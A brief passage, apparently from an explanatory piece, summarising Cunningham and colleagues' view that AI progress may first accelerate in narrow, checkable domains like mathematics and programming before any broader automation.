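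Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, which fits the evidence that AI does best at tasks with checkable answers. Mathematics and programming could advance very fast for some years while most of the economy grew at close to its usual rate. The narrow systems might also discover something that makes AI much better at everything else, such as a way to learn a job from a few examples, and broad automation could follow quickly.
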